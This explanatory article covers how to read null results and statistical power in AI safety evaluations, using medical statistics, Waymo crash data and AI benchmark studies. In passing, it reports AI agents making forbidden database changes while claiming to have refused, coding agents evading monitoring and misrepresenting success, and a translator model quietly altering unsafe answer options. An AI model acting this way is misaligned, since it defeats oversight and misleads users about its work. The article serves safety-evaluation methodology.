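# Reading null results in AI safety studies when the most dangerous behavior has the least data

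## What a null result is and what a significance test tells you

A study has a null result when researchers look for an effect or behavior and do not detect it. Null results are common in AI safety research. Before a company releases an AI model, its staff or outside testers usually run the model many times in situations that might bring out dangerous behavior, such as sabotaging its assigned work or helping someone build a weapon, and count how often that behavior occurs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Often the testers find nothing. How much reassurance that should give is a statistical question, and medical statisticians worked out much of the answer decades ago.

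One invented report reads "0 of 50 runs showed sabotage," and another reads "no significant difference between the two models, p = 0.4."

These are two different kinds of null result. "0 of 50" is a zero count. The testers gave one model fifty opportunities to commit sabotage and saw no instance of it. The report about two models is a non-significant comparison. Sabotage may well have been seen in that study, but the test did not detect a difference between the models. Suppose there were 2 instances in 100 runs for an older model and 4 in 100 for a newer one. Although the observed rate doubled, "no significant difference" would still be a correct description of the test result.

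Each run in these reports is a trial, meaning one independent opportunity for the behavior to occur. In other studies a trial may be a prompt, a campaign or a human participant. In a medical "clinical trial", which is a whole study, each patient is one trial in this sense. Each observed instance of sabotage is an event. The base rate is how often the behavior occurs per trial under the conditions studied. Testers can't observe the base rate directly. They count events, and the count varies by chance around the number expected from the base rate.

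### The p-value and the confidence interval

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. In the invented comparison, the null hypothesis is that both models have the same base rate of sabotage. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. So p = 0.4 means that two models with identical base rates would show a difference at least this large in about 40% of repetitions of the study. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

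A result of p = 0.4 does not mean there is a 40% chance that the models are equally safe. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading first among 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that it is true. They add that whenever p is less than 1, some other hypothesis fits the data better than the null hypothesis. In the invented comparison, the best-fitting hypothesis is that the newer model commits sabotage two percentage points more often.

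A 95% confidence interval shows which of those other hypotheses are compatible with the data. It comes from testing every possible difference, instead of only zero, and keeping those with a p-value above 0.05. For rates of 2 in 100 for the older model and 4 in 100 for the newer one, the interval runs from about 2.7 percentage points in the newer model's favor to 6.7 points against it. The newer model could therefore be slightly safer or much more dangerous. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many studies contain the true difference, but this does not mean that any one published interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

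The table below keeps the observed rates at 2% and 4% and changes only the number of runs. The p-values come from an ordinary chi-squared test.

| Runs per model | Sabotage events | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 and 4 | 0.41 | −2.7 to +6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 20 and 40 | 0.009 | +0.5 to +3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 100 and 200 | below 0.000001 | +1.3 to +2.7 points |

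(An exact test, which suits counts as small as 2 and 4 better, gives 0.68 for the 100-run study. The conclusion is the same.)

The newer model's observed rate is twice the older one's in every row, yet the difference is not significant with 100 runs and highly significant with 5,000. This is because a p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. A reader who sees only "p = 0.4" therefore can't tell a small difference measured precisely from a large one measured imprecisely. The interval distinguishes them, because its position reflects the size of the effect and its width reflects the amount of data.

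The same mixing can make two studies that agree appear to conflict. Greenland and colleagues imagine two clinical trials that both observe a difference of 3 units. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 2 in the first trial and 1 in the second, so the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Anyone who sorts studies into significant and non-significant would say that the second trial contradicts the first.

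Readers with scientific training make these mistakes routinely. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026). In research on Australian university students, 39% took non-significant results to mean "no effect" when shown significance tests, compared with only 13% when shown confidence intervals. Intervals help, but the review found that people misread them in other ways.

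### False negatives and power

A false negative is a null result when the effect is real. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real, and the false-negative rate is one minus the power. Suppose the newer model's true rate of sabotage is 4% and the older model's is 2%. A study with 100 runs per model has a power of about 13%, so roughly seven out of eight such studies would miss the doubling. With 5,000 runs per model, a miss would be very unlikely.

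Power is defined only for a specific effect size. The same 100 runs per model would almost always detect a difference between rates of 2% and 20%. A claim that a study was "well powered" is incomplete unless it gives the effect size.

Fayers and Machin (1995), in *Sample size*, describe a clinical trial of two operations for stomach cancer that the UK Medical Research Council designed in 1985. The planners expected 20% of patients to survive five years after conventional surgery and thought a more radical operation might raise this to 34%. With 400 patients, the trial would have a 90% chance of a significant result if the improvement was real. This chance is called the trial's power. With 200 patients it would fall to 66%, so about a third of such trials would miss a life-saving improvement. Fayers and Machin treat 80% power as a realistic lower limit in most contexts, and argue that a non-significant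 result from a study with very low power leaves the question unresolved.

Studies that test for a danger arguably need a stricter standard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI adds to people's ability to cause harm, calls for at least 95% power, on the grounds that a false alarm is less harmful than overlooking a model that helps a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold. Ordinary behavioral science usually guards more strictly against false alarms than against missed effects.

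### When absence is evidence

The best-known warning about null results is Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). The two medical statisticians objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the researchers have shown there is no difference, when usually they have only failed to show that there is one.

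Their main example is a comparison of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the difference they considered clinically worthwhile had existed, they would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

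A test with a cut-off of 0.05 also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. The octreotide study was therefore about 95% likely to end in "no significant difference" whether the treatments differed by the stated amount or did not differ at all. Its null result could not help anyone choose between those two possibilities.

Many weak null results do not add up to a strong one. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect. When researchers pooled the data, the treatment was found to cut deaths by 22%, a highly significant result. The non-significant trials had long delayed recognition of this benefit. Greenland and colleagues give a numerical example in which five studies each have p = 0.10, so none is significant, but a standard method of combining them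 gives p = 0.01.

Taken literally, though, the slogan goes too far. John D. Cook, who writes a blog on applied mathematics, complained in 2011 that it confuses evidence with proof. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is excellent evidence, though not proof, that dodos are extinct. Scientists believed that the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. Several of Cook's readers replied that the argument works only if somebody has actually looked. Checking the back yard once and finding no dodo provides very little evidence that dodos are extinct.

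The more likely testers were to see a behavior if it were present, the stronger the evidence that it is absent when they don't see it. Suppose a report finds sabotage in 0 of 50 runs. If the model's base rate were 10%, fifty clean runs would happen about 0.5% of the time, so the result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But fifty clean runs would happen about 61% of the time at a base rate of 1%, 95% of the time at 0.1%, and 100% of the time for a model that never commits sabotage. Fifty runs are therefore a good test for frequent sabotage but almost no test for sabotage that happens once in a thousand runs. Kaur reaches the same conclusion for AI safety benchmarks in general.

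Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this rule the Probabilistic View and argues that it does not fit sciences such as paleogeology, where researchers appeal to missing evidence even though they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer argues that such appeals are justified because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That seems a fair defense of using a null result to decide what to study next. It helps much less in deciding whether a model is safe to release, which requires knowing how likely the danger is now.

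### Events carry the information

The number of trials is a poor guide for judging a study of rare behavior. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) told cancer doctors that a study in which 50 of 100 patients die is about as sensitive as one in which 50 of 1,000 die. Fayers and Machin explain why with an extreme case in which researchers have recruited every patient and none has died. The researchers then have no information about which treatment keeps people alive longer.

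The power calculation for the stomach cancer study depended on the number of deaths. The study's designers wanted 400 patients because they expected about 270 of them to die. An interim analysis later suggested that patients were living longer than expected, which would mean fewer deaths by the planned analysis date. The steering committee kept the target of 400 patients and was prepared to postpone the analysis until enough of them had died.

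For the estimate of a single rate, the arithmetic is short. When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A count of D events therefore has a standard error of about √D. Dividing by D gives the error relative to the estimate:

relative standard error = √D / D = 1/√D

When events are rare, the relative standard error of an estimated rate depends almost entirely on the number of events. It is about 50% with four events, 20% with 25, and 10% with 100. Four acts of sabotage in 100 runs give an estimated rate of 4%, and four in 100,000 runs give 0.004%, but both estimates have a standard error of about half their own size. More runs reduce the relative error only if they produce more events.

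The US National Center for Health Statistics does not publish death rates based on too few deaths. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* that the center used to require at least 20 deaths, and that from the 2023 data onward it requires at least 10 and also limits the width of the confidence interval. The minimum applies regardless of population size. By the same standard, a company that saw 3 harmful outputs in 10,000 prompts would have too few events to publish a rate.

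Comparisons between groups also need many events. Peto and colleagues consider a treatment that prevents a third of deaths. A trial in which about 250 patients die has a better than 95% chance of detecting the benefit, while one in which about 25 die has a 25% chance. Even if the two groups fare about equally well after 250 deaths, the true difference could still be 20% in either direction. The invented comparison of two models, with 100 runs each, had six events in total.

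The formula fails for a zero count because it would require dividing by zero. The number of trials still limits how high the base rate could plausibly be. Fifty runs without an event are very weak evidence against a rate of one in a thousand, but five thousand would be strong evidence, since a model with that rate would produce no events in that many runs less than 1% of the time.

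## Why the most dangerous behaviors are sampled least

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 transcripts of its model's conversations with users, and 10 of them (0.1%) fall in the most serious category, such as requests for help with biological weapons. If the model misbehaves in 1% of such conversations, the chance that these 10 transcripts contain no misbehavior is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Even at a misbehavior rate of 20%, the chance is about 11%.

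Help with software might make up 40% of the same sample, or 4,000 transcripts. If the model misbehaves in 1% of those too, the reviewers can expect about 40 events, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 16%. The model misbehaves at the same rate in both categories, but the reviewers have enough data to measure that rate only in the less dangerous one.

The expected number of events in a category is the number of trials multiplied by the base rate. Both tend to be small for dangerous behavior, for reasons that include ordinary traffic patterns and the law.

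### Low base rates and fixed budgets

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe problem, in which the assistant might confirm a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That is more than 1,100 cases, but a study of 1,000 conversations would have a 47% chance of containing none. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases a day.

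The researchers also searched for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%, but they found no case of a distorted value judgment. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the zero count as proof that this never happened, because a user who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

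Some serious misbehavior is common enough to study directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with AI systems that write software. It reports severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170 sessions per behavior. But Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as contested and largely unmeasured, so testers planning a study don't know how many trials they need.

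Drawing transcripts at random makes the shortage worse, because it spreads a fixed testing budget over categories in proportion to their traffic. In the Claude data, software development accounted for about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of the kinds studied. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried such a risk, but these conversations were a much smaller share of traffic. With a random sample, reviewers would therefore spend about 40% of their time on software development, where these risks were least common.

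Public test sets are often small even before anyone divides them into categories. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used datasets for testing "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, had only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Researchers often tested on a subset of 159, 100, 50 or even 40. One reason is the amount of computation required. At its default settings, a widely used automated attack runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt.

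Beyer and colleagues calculate that when an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. If those prompts covered ten kinds of harm equally, each kind would have only 15 prompts, and 7 successes out of 15 would give an interval of about 21% to 73%. A dataset that is barely large enough to estimate the overall success rate can therefore be nearly useless for estimating the rate in the one category a reader cares about.

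### What one observation costs

A computer can grade millions of short answers cheaply, but testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon usually takes human participants, expert graders and sometimes a laboratory. Each trial is therefore expensive, so studies are small. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, designs with too little statistical power dominate this literature.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such study. The company tested whether a pre-release version of its model, Beam, helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Participants had no access to a laboratory, and a subject-matter expert scored their final plans against 14 indicators of success. Fewer plans in the Beam group scored above zero, and its highest score was lower.

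Reflection cautions that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and says it can therefore conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. This does not follow, because it usually takes more data to show that neither model helps than to rank the two. A sample too small to rank them is a reason to leave open whether either one helps. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

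Expert time is costly even without a laboratory. For *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers spent $20,545.50 on about one week of chemists' work checking an automated grader.

Testing a model's hacking ability can cost more. In July 2026, the head of one testing company told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that a client wanted a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten trials, each using a different flaw, could therefore cost up to $1 million before anyone ran the model. Other testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that access caps ruled out large evaluations.

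### Legal and ethical limits

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and legal and ethical constraints limit what researchers may do. More money would therefore not solve the whole problem. Some evaluators also withhold their results entirely because the information is sensitive, so readers may not see even the data that exist.

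*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews with experts who had run studies with human participants. Laboratory tasks can injure participants. A study may be able to supply equipment for only one of several techniques that could accomplish the same task. A company that wants results before a release may not have time for a long study.

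Researchers cannot ethically ask novices to make a real pathogen, so they substitute safer tasks, as in a 2026 laboratory trial of AI help in biology. They can collect as many observations of these tasks as their resources allow, but they deliberately run no trials of the outcome people fear. The absence of that outcome from their data is therefore not evidence about how likely it is.

### Items that disappear from the test

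Researchers may write dangerous test questions but never give some of them to the model. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories of safety. It leaves out an eighth category, sensitive political topics, because the right answers might differ between Chinese and English contexts.

Several Chinese companies offered their models only through online services that blocked sensitive queries and limited the number of requests. To test these models, Zhang and colleagues removed all questions with highly sensitive keywords and then, because of the request limits, chose 300 of the remaining questions from each category, for a total of 2,100. The request limits may account for most of the reduction, and they need not bias the results. The keyword filter is the greater problem because it removed questions for being sensitive. One company's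 service still blocked the remaining questions on unfairness and illegal activities, and the published table shows a dash instead of a score for both categories.

AI models can also refuse to help build a test. Zhang and colleagues tried translating their questions with ChatGPT, but it sometimes refused for safety reasons and sometimes turned an unsafe answer option into a safe one, so they switched to a commercial translation service. The second problem is worse for people building a test because a changed answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

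*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies importance sampling, a way of estimating the probability of rare outputs. The researchers wanted 25 rewordings of each of 313 harmful queries and chose Grok-3 to write them because it refused less often than comparable models. Grok-3 still refused to paraphrase four queries, leaving 309. Those four were only 1.3% of the dataset, but all of them were about biosecurity, one of the most dangerous subjects.

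For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one of those rewordings raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Nobody knows whether rewording would have had a similar effect on the four missing queries.

### How improvement removes the data

Safety training and greater capability can make harmful behavior less common, which is good for users but leaves testers with fewer cases to study. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows this unusually clearly in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools instead of only producing text. Khurdi asked whether an audit that runs each task once can find the tasks on which an agent does damage.

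Khurdi gave nine models 20 tasks each in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. In one task, the agent is asked to reopen an incident report and advance a change request that needs a board's approval. The board has not approved the request, so the agent should reopen the report but not advance the request. Each model did 208 runs, with 16 on each of six tasks and 8 on each of the other fourteen. Three of the models made 16 extra runs of the approval task. Every run began with a fresh copy of the database.

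After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and counted any change not on the task's list of allowed changes as damage. No AI model judged the results. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe.

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, damaged the database on 7 of the 20 tasks, and the most capable of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, damaged it on 1. But no model damaged the database on every run of any task, so a single run could always show no damage.

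The miss rate measures how often that would happen. Khurdi took every pair of a model and a task in which damage occurred at least once. If x of a pair's n runs did damage, a single run chosen at random misses the problem with probability

miss = 1 − x/n

and the overall miss rate is the average over all pairs. Among the four models used to develop the tasks, there were 13 such pairs with 8 runs each. Damage occurred in 21 of these 104 runs, so the miss rate is 1 − 21/104, or 0.80. An auditor who ran each of these pairs once would on average overlook four out of five.

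The true figure is probably higher, because a pair is included only if at least one of its 8 runs caused damage. A pair that causes damage in 1% of runs has about a 92% chance of showing none in 8 runs and being excluded. The miss rate for any included pair is therefore at most 87.5%, since at least one of its 8 runs caused damage.

Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run of the task would show no damage 84% of the time, and four runs would still be slightly more likely than not to show none. An auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

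We can also use the published counts to make a calculation for a whole audit that runs each of the 20 tasks once. The table treats the observed damage rates as the true rates and lists the models roughly from least to most capable.

| Model | Tasks with damage | Chance that the audit sees any damage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 79% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 93% |
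| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 16% |

An audit would probably catch the smallest model doing something wrong and find nothing wrong with Opus 4.6, although both can do damage. The decline is uneven, and the percentages are rough. For example, Llama 3.3 70B did damage on the approval task in 3 of 8 runs in one batch and 12 of 16 in another. Khurdi does not rank the models by damage rate, partly because they ran on different companies' servers, and notes that they differ in training as well as capability.

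The shortage left the study with too little data for its own confirmation test. Khurdi had planned to confirm the miss rate on three models that played no part in designing the tasks, and had decided in advance that this would take at least 8 damaging pairs. The three models produced only 5, with an average miss rate of 0.575. Adding weaker models would have supplied the missing pairs, but Khurdi considered this gaming the rule and reported the result as underpowered.

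None of these figures measures how often agents do damage in ordinary use. Khurdi wrote the tasks to make damage frequent, because a study with almost no damage could not have measured how repeatable damage is.

### Crashes sorted by severity

Road safety researchers face the same problem, because minor crashes are much more common than deadly ones. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes its crash rates next to the rates expected of human drivers in the same areas, and these figures imply the following counts.

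| Crash type | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Relative standard error of Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 7% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 58% |

The rate estimates get less precise as crashes get more severe, even though all three rows cover the same miles. Fatal crashes have no row of their own because Waymo counts them with serious injuries. The data can include at most about three fatal crashes.

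Three events are still enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer severe crashes than human drivers, who would have had about 58. But three events would not be enough to tell whether a new version of the software was twice as dangerous as the last. AI developers usually face this harder comparison between two systems that both rarely misbehave.

Splitting the data by city makes the counts even smaller. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death, meaning it had none. Human drivers would average only about two such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would still have none about 15% of the time.

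### Sampling rare categories on purpose

Testers don't have to sample in proportion to traffic. In stratified sampling, they divide the cases into categories, called strata, and decide how many to take from each. Oversampling a category means taking more cases from it than its share of traffic would give. Equal allocation means taking the same number from every category.

Either choice distorts a simple overall average. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of the gravest ones. If half the sample comes from each group, about 5% of the sampled conversations will contain misbehavior. The gravest group is only 0.1% of traffic, however, so the rate that users experience is about 0.11%. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each category's rate by its share of traffic:

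overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two categories' shares of traffic, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates of misbehavior observed in them.

The table below continues the example of the company with a budget of 10,000 transcripts, with a misbehavior rate of 1% in both categories. The last column gives the standard error of the reweighted overall rate.

| Allocation | Ordinary | Gravest | Expected events in gravest | Chance of none in gravest | Standard error, overall |
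|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.099 points |
| Oversampled | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.105 points |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | practically zero | 0.141 points |

Moving about a tenth of the budget to the most serious category yields about ten events where there was almost no information, and makes the overall estimate only about 5% less precise. Equal allocation gives a better estimate for the most serious category but increases the overall standard error by about 40%. The middle row looks like the best trade-off for most safety questions.

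The larger expense in oversampling is finding the cases. If one conversation in a thousand belongs to the gravest category, the company has to search about a million conversations to collect 1,000. Sharma and colleagues made such a search affordable by having a small AI model discard irrelevant conversations before a larger model classified the rest. In their validation, this screening kept almost 90% of conversations with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor, so it lost more than 10%. If those were the subtler cases, the final sample would underrepresent them.

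Testers can also write artificial cases when they can't find enough real ones. Zhang and colleagues had too few questions on mental health, illegal activities and privacy, so they asked ChatGPT to generate more and checked them by hand. The ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo then scored 89.7% on the generated questions about illegal activities and 78.5% on the others. Artificial cases also have no natural share of traffic, so reweighting can't turn their results into a rate for ordinary use.

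Equal allocation is simple and common. *SALAD-Bench* (2024), another safety benchmark, drew the same number of harmful questions from each category for a multiple-choice test of about 4,000 questions. This keeps small categories in the sample, but an unweighted average over the categories doesn't reflect how often real users ask about each one. Splitting a modest number of questions equally among dozens of categories may also leave too few in any category to detect rare behavior.

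Reweighting requires known traffic shares and corrects only for measured differences. Waymo weights human crash rates by the areas where its cars drive, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't correct for time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages. Weighting also can't restore cases that are missing altogether. The subset of SafetyBench has exactly 300 questions in every category, but none contains the keywords that the filters would have blocked.

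## How many independent trials a test needs

Whether 300 questions per category are enough depends on how large a difference the testers want to detect. Before the study begins, they can do a power calculation, in which they choose an effect that would matter, decide how often they are willing to miss it, and calculate how many trials they need. Rare behaviors usually require thousands of trials per model, and more if the trials are not independent.

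### The sample-size formula

Suppose a company believes that new safety training has cut its model's rate of harmful answers from p₁ to p₂. It plans to test the old and new models on equal numbers of prompts. A standard formula for the number it needs is:

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of independent trials in each group, here the prompts given to each model.
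- zα is how many standard errors from zero the observed difference must be to count as significant. With a cut-off of 0.05, it is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only, and 1.960 for a two-sided test.
- zβ depends on the power the company wants. It is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.645 for 95%.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no trial, so the square brackets hold the chance variation from both groups.
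- p₁ − p₂ is the effect the company wants to detect.

The standard error of the observed difference is the square root of the bracketed term divided by n. If the true difference were zα standard errors, the observed difference would fall below the cut-off about half the time, so the power would be about 50%. For more power, the true difference must exceed the cut-off by zβ standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to (zα + zβ) standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

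Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with a one-sided test and 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per group. The squared sum of the z values is 6.183, the bracketed term is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and the squared difference is 0.005² = 0.000025, so n = 6.183 × 0.014875 / 0.000025. A two-sided test requires about 4,670 prompts per group.

The same calculation for other rates shows that rarer harms require more trials. Each row gives the number of trials needed to detect a halving of the rate, using a one-sided test with 80% power.

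| Fall in the harm rate | Prompts per group | Expected events, both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 341 | 51 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 | 55 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,065 | 56 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 370,923 | 56 |

Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 55 harmful answers, however rare such answers are. Each time the harm rate falls by a factor of ten, the company therefore needs about ten times as many prompts to find that many.

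Smaller effects need many more prompts because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.9% would take about 116,000 prompts per group and more than 2,000 events across both groups.

A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer prompts than a two-sided test. However, a one-sided test for improvement can't distinguish a model that has become more harmful from one that has not changed, since neither gives a significant result. It suits a company that wants to show its training worked, but a regulator worried that a new model might be more harmful needs a test that can detect that.

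### The power of eight safety test suites

Kaur compared eight widely used safety test suites with this requirement. For each suite size, Kaur simulated 8,000 studies of two models, one with a harm rate of 1% and the other with 0.5%, and counted how often a one-sided test found a significant difference. None of the suites reached 80% power. The results for four of them were:

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
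|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (the reduced version) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as the two most widely cited collections of harmful requests. If a company halved its model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test with AdvBench would find no significant improvement about three times in four. If the rate instead doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a one-sided test for deterioration would miss the change just as often. AdvBench would need about seven times as many requests to detect either change 80% of the time.

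Kaur assumed a harm rate of 1% for every suite, based on sparse published estimates, and did not measure the actual rates. The power figures describe what a suite of a given size could detect if the rate were 1%. If the rate were 8%, four of the eight suites would have enough power to detect a halving, which by the formula takes about 433 prompts per group.

The figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are more relevant to a reader interested in harmful answers than those for XSTest and SafetyBench, the suites at the two ends of the range. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither counts harmful answers to harmful requests. Kaur includes them because companies cite all eight suites to support similar claims about safety.

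### Minimum detectable effect

The budget or the size of a public test set often fixes the number of trials. Researchers can then solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect the study would detect with a stated power. Readers can use it to quickly judge a non-significant comparison, because the study had a substantial chance of missing any smaller effect.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six AI models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside "scaffolds", programs that break a task into steps or have the model criticize its own first answer. Gringras assumed that 90% of answers would be safe without a scaffold. With 500 questions per group and a significance cut-off of 0.05, the study had 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points for one model on one benchmark. If a scaffold lowered the safe share by 2 points, to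 88%, the power of the same comparison would be about 17%.

The minimum detectable effect also depends on the assumed starting rate. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 33.8% of answers were safe without a scaffold. At that rate, 500 questions per group would give 80% power to detect a drop only if it was about 8 points or larger.

Gringras gained precision by pooling four benchmarks, which gave most models about 2,500 answers per condition. With that many answers, the formula gives a minimum detectable drop of about 2.5 points from a 90% baseline. But pooling can also hide opposite effects. One scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging the two models would give a gain of one point.

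For rare harms, a study may be too small to detect any improvement reliably. Suppose testers give 520 prompts to an old model with a harm rate of 1% and to a new model that never produces harm. They can expect about five harmful answers from the old model. An exact one-sided test requires a result of at least 5 to 0 for significance, and the old model will produce fewer than five harmful answers about 40% of the time, so the study would often miss even the complete elimination of harm. The study would have 80% power to detect an increase only if the new model's harm rate rose to about 3.2%, more than triple the old rate.

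Researchers should choose the effect they need to detect before they see the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers studies that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, tells researchers to name one primary outcome in advance, document its minimum detectable effect, and set a threshold for practical importance. The minimum detectable effect can be well above that threshold. For example, a study might be able to detect only a tripling of risk when a doubling would already be unacceptable.

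### Correcting for many comparisons

Safety reports rarely test only one thing. If testers compare two identical models in ten independent categories of harm, each with a cut-off of 0.05, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The usual remedy is a stricter cut-off. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides it by the number of tests, so with ten categories a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

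The Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Gringras used, gives the same protection but loses less power. It compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

Either correction lowers power unless the researchers add trials. A two-sided test with 4,670 prompts per group has 80% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Under a cut-off of 0.005, power drops to about 50%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 7,920 prompts per group.

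The categories with the fewest events lose the largest share of their power. The table assumes that one model's harm rate is half the other's in every category and uses the same approximation as the sample-size formula.

| Expected events in the two groups | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 98% | 90% |
| 40 and 20 | 73% | 41% |
| 10 and 5 | 25% | 6% |

The correction reduces power by less than a tenth for the category with 150 expected events and by about three quarters for the one with 15. If the common category is rude language and the rare one is help with weapons, the study can still detect changes in rudeness almost as well as before, but it has little chance of detecting changes in weapons help.

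With very few events, a significant result is impossible. Suppose two groups are the same size and all the harmful answers in a category come from one of them, which is the most lopsided result possible. An exact two-sided test then needs at least six events to reach p < 0.05 and nine to reach p < 0.005. A category with eight events in total can't reach the corrected cut-off of 0.005, however the events are split between the groups.

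### Missed dangers and false alarms

Researchers disagree about how strict statistical tests should be in studies of uplift, here meaning the extra ability to cause harm that AI gives people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for 95% power because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and for lenient corrections for multiple tests because strict methods such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. It also recommends publishing both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals, so readers can see which results lose significance after correction.

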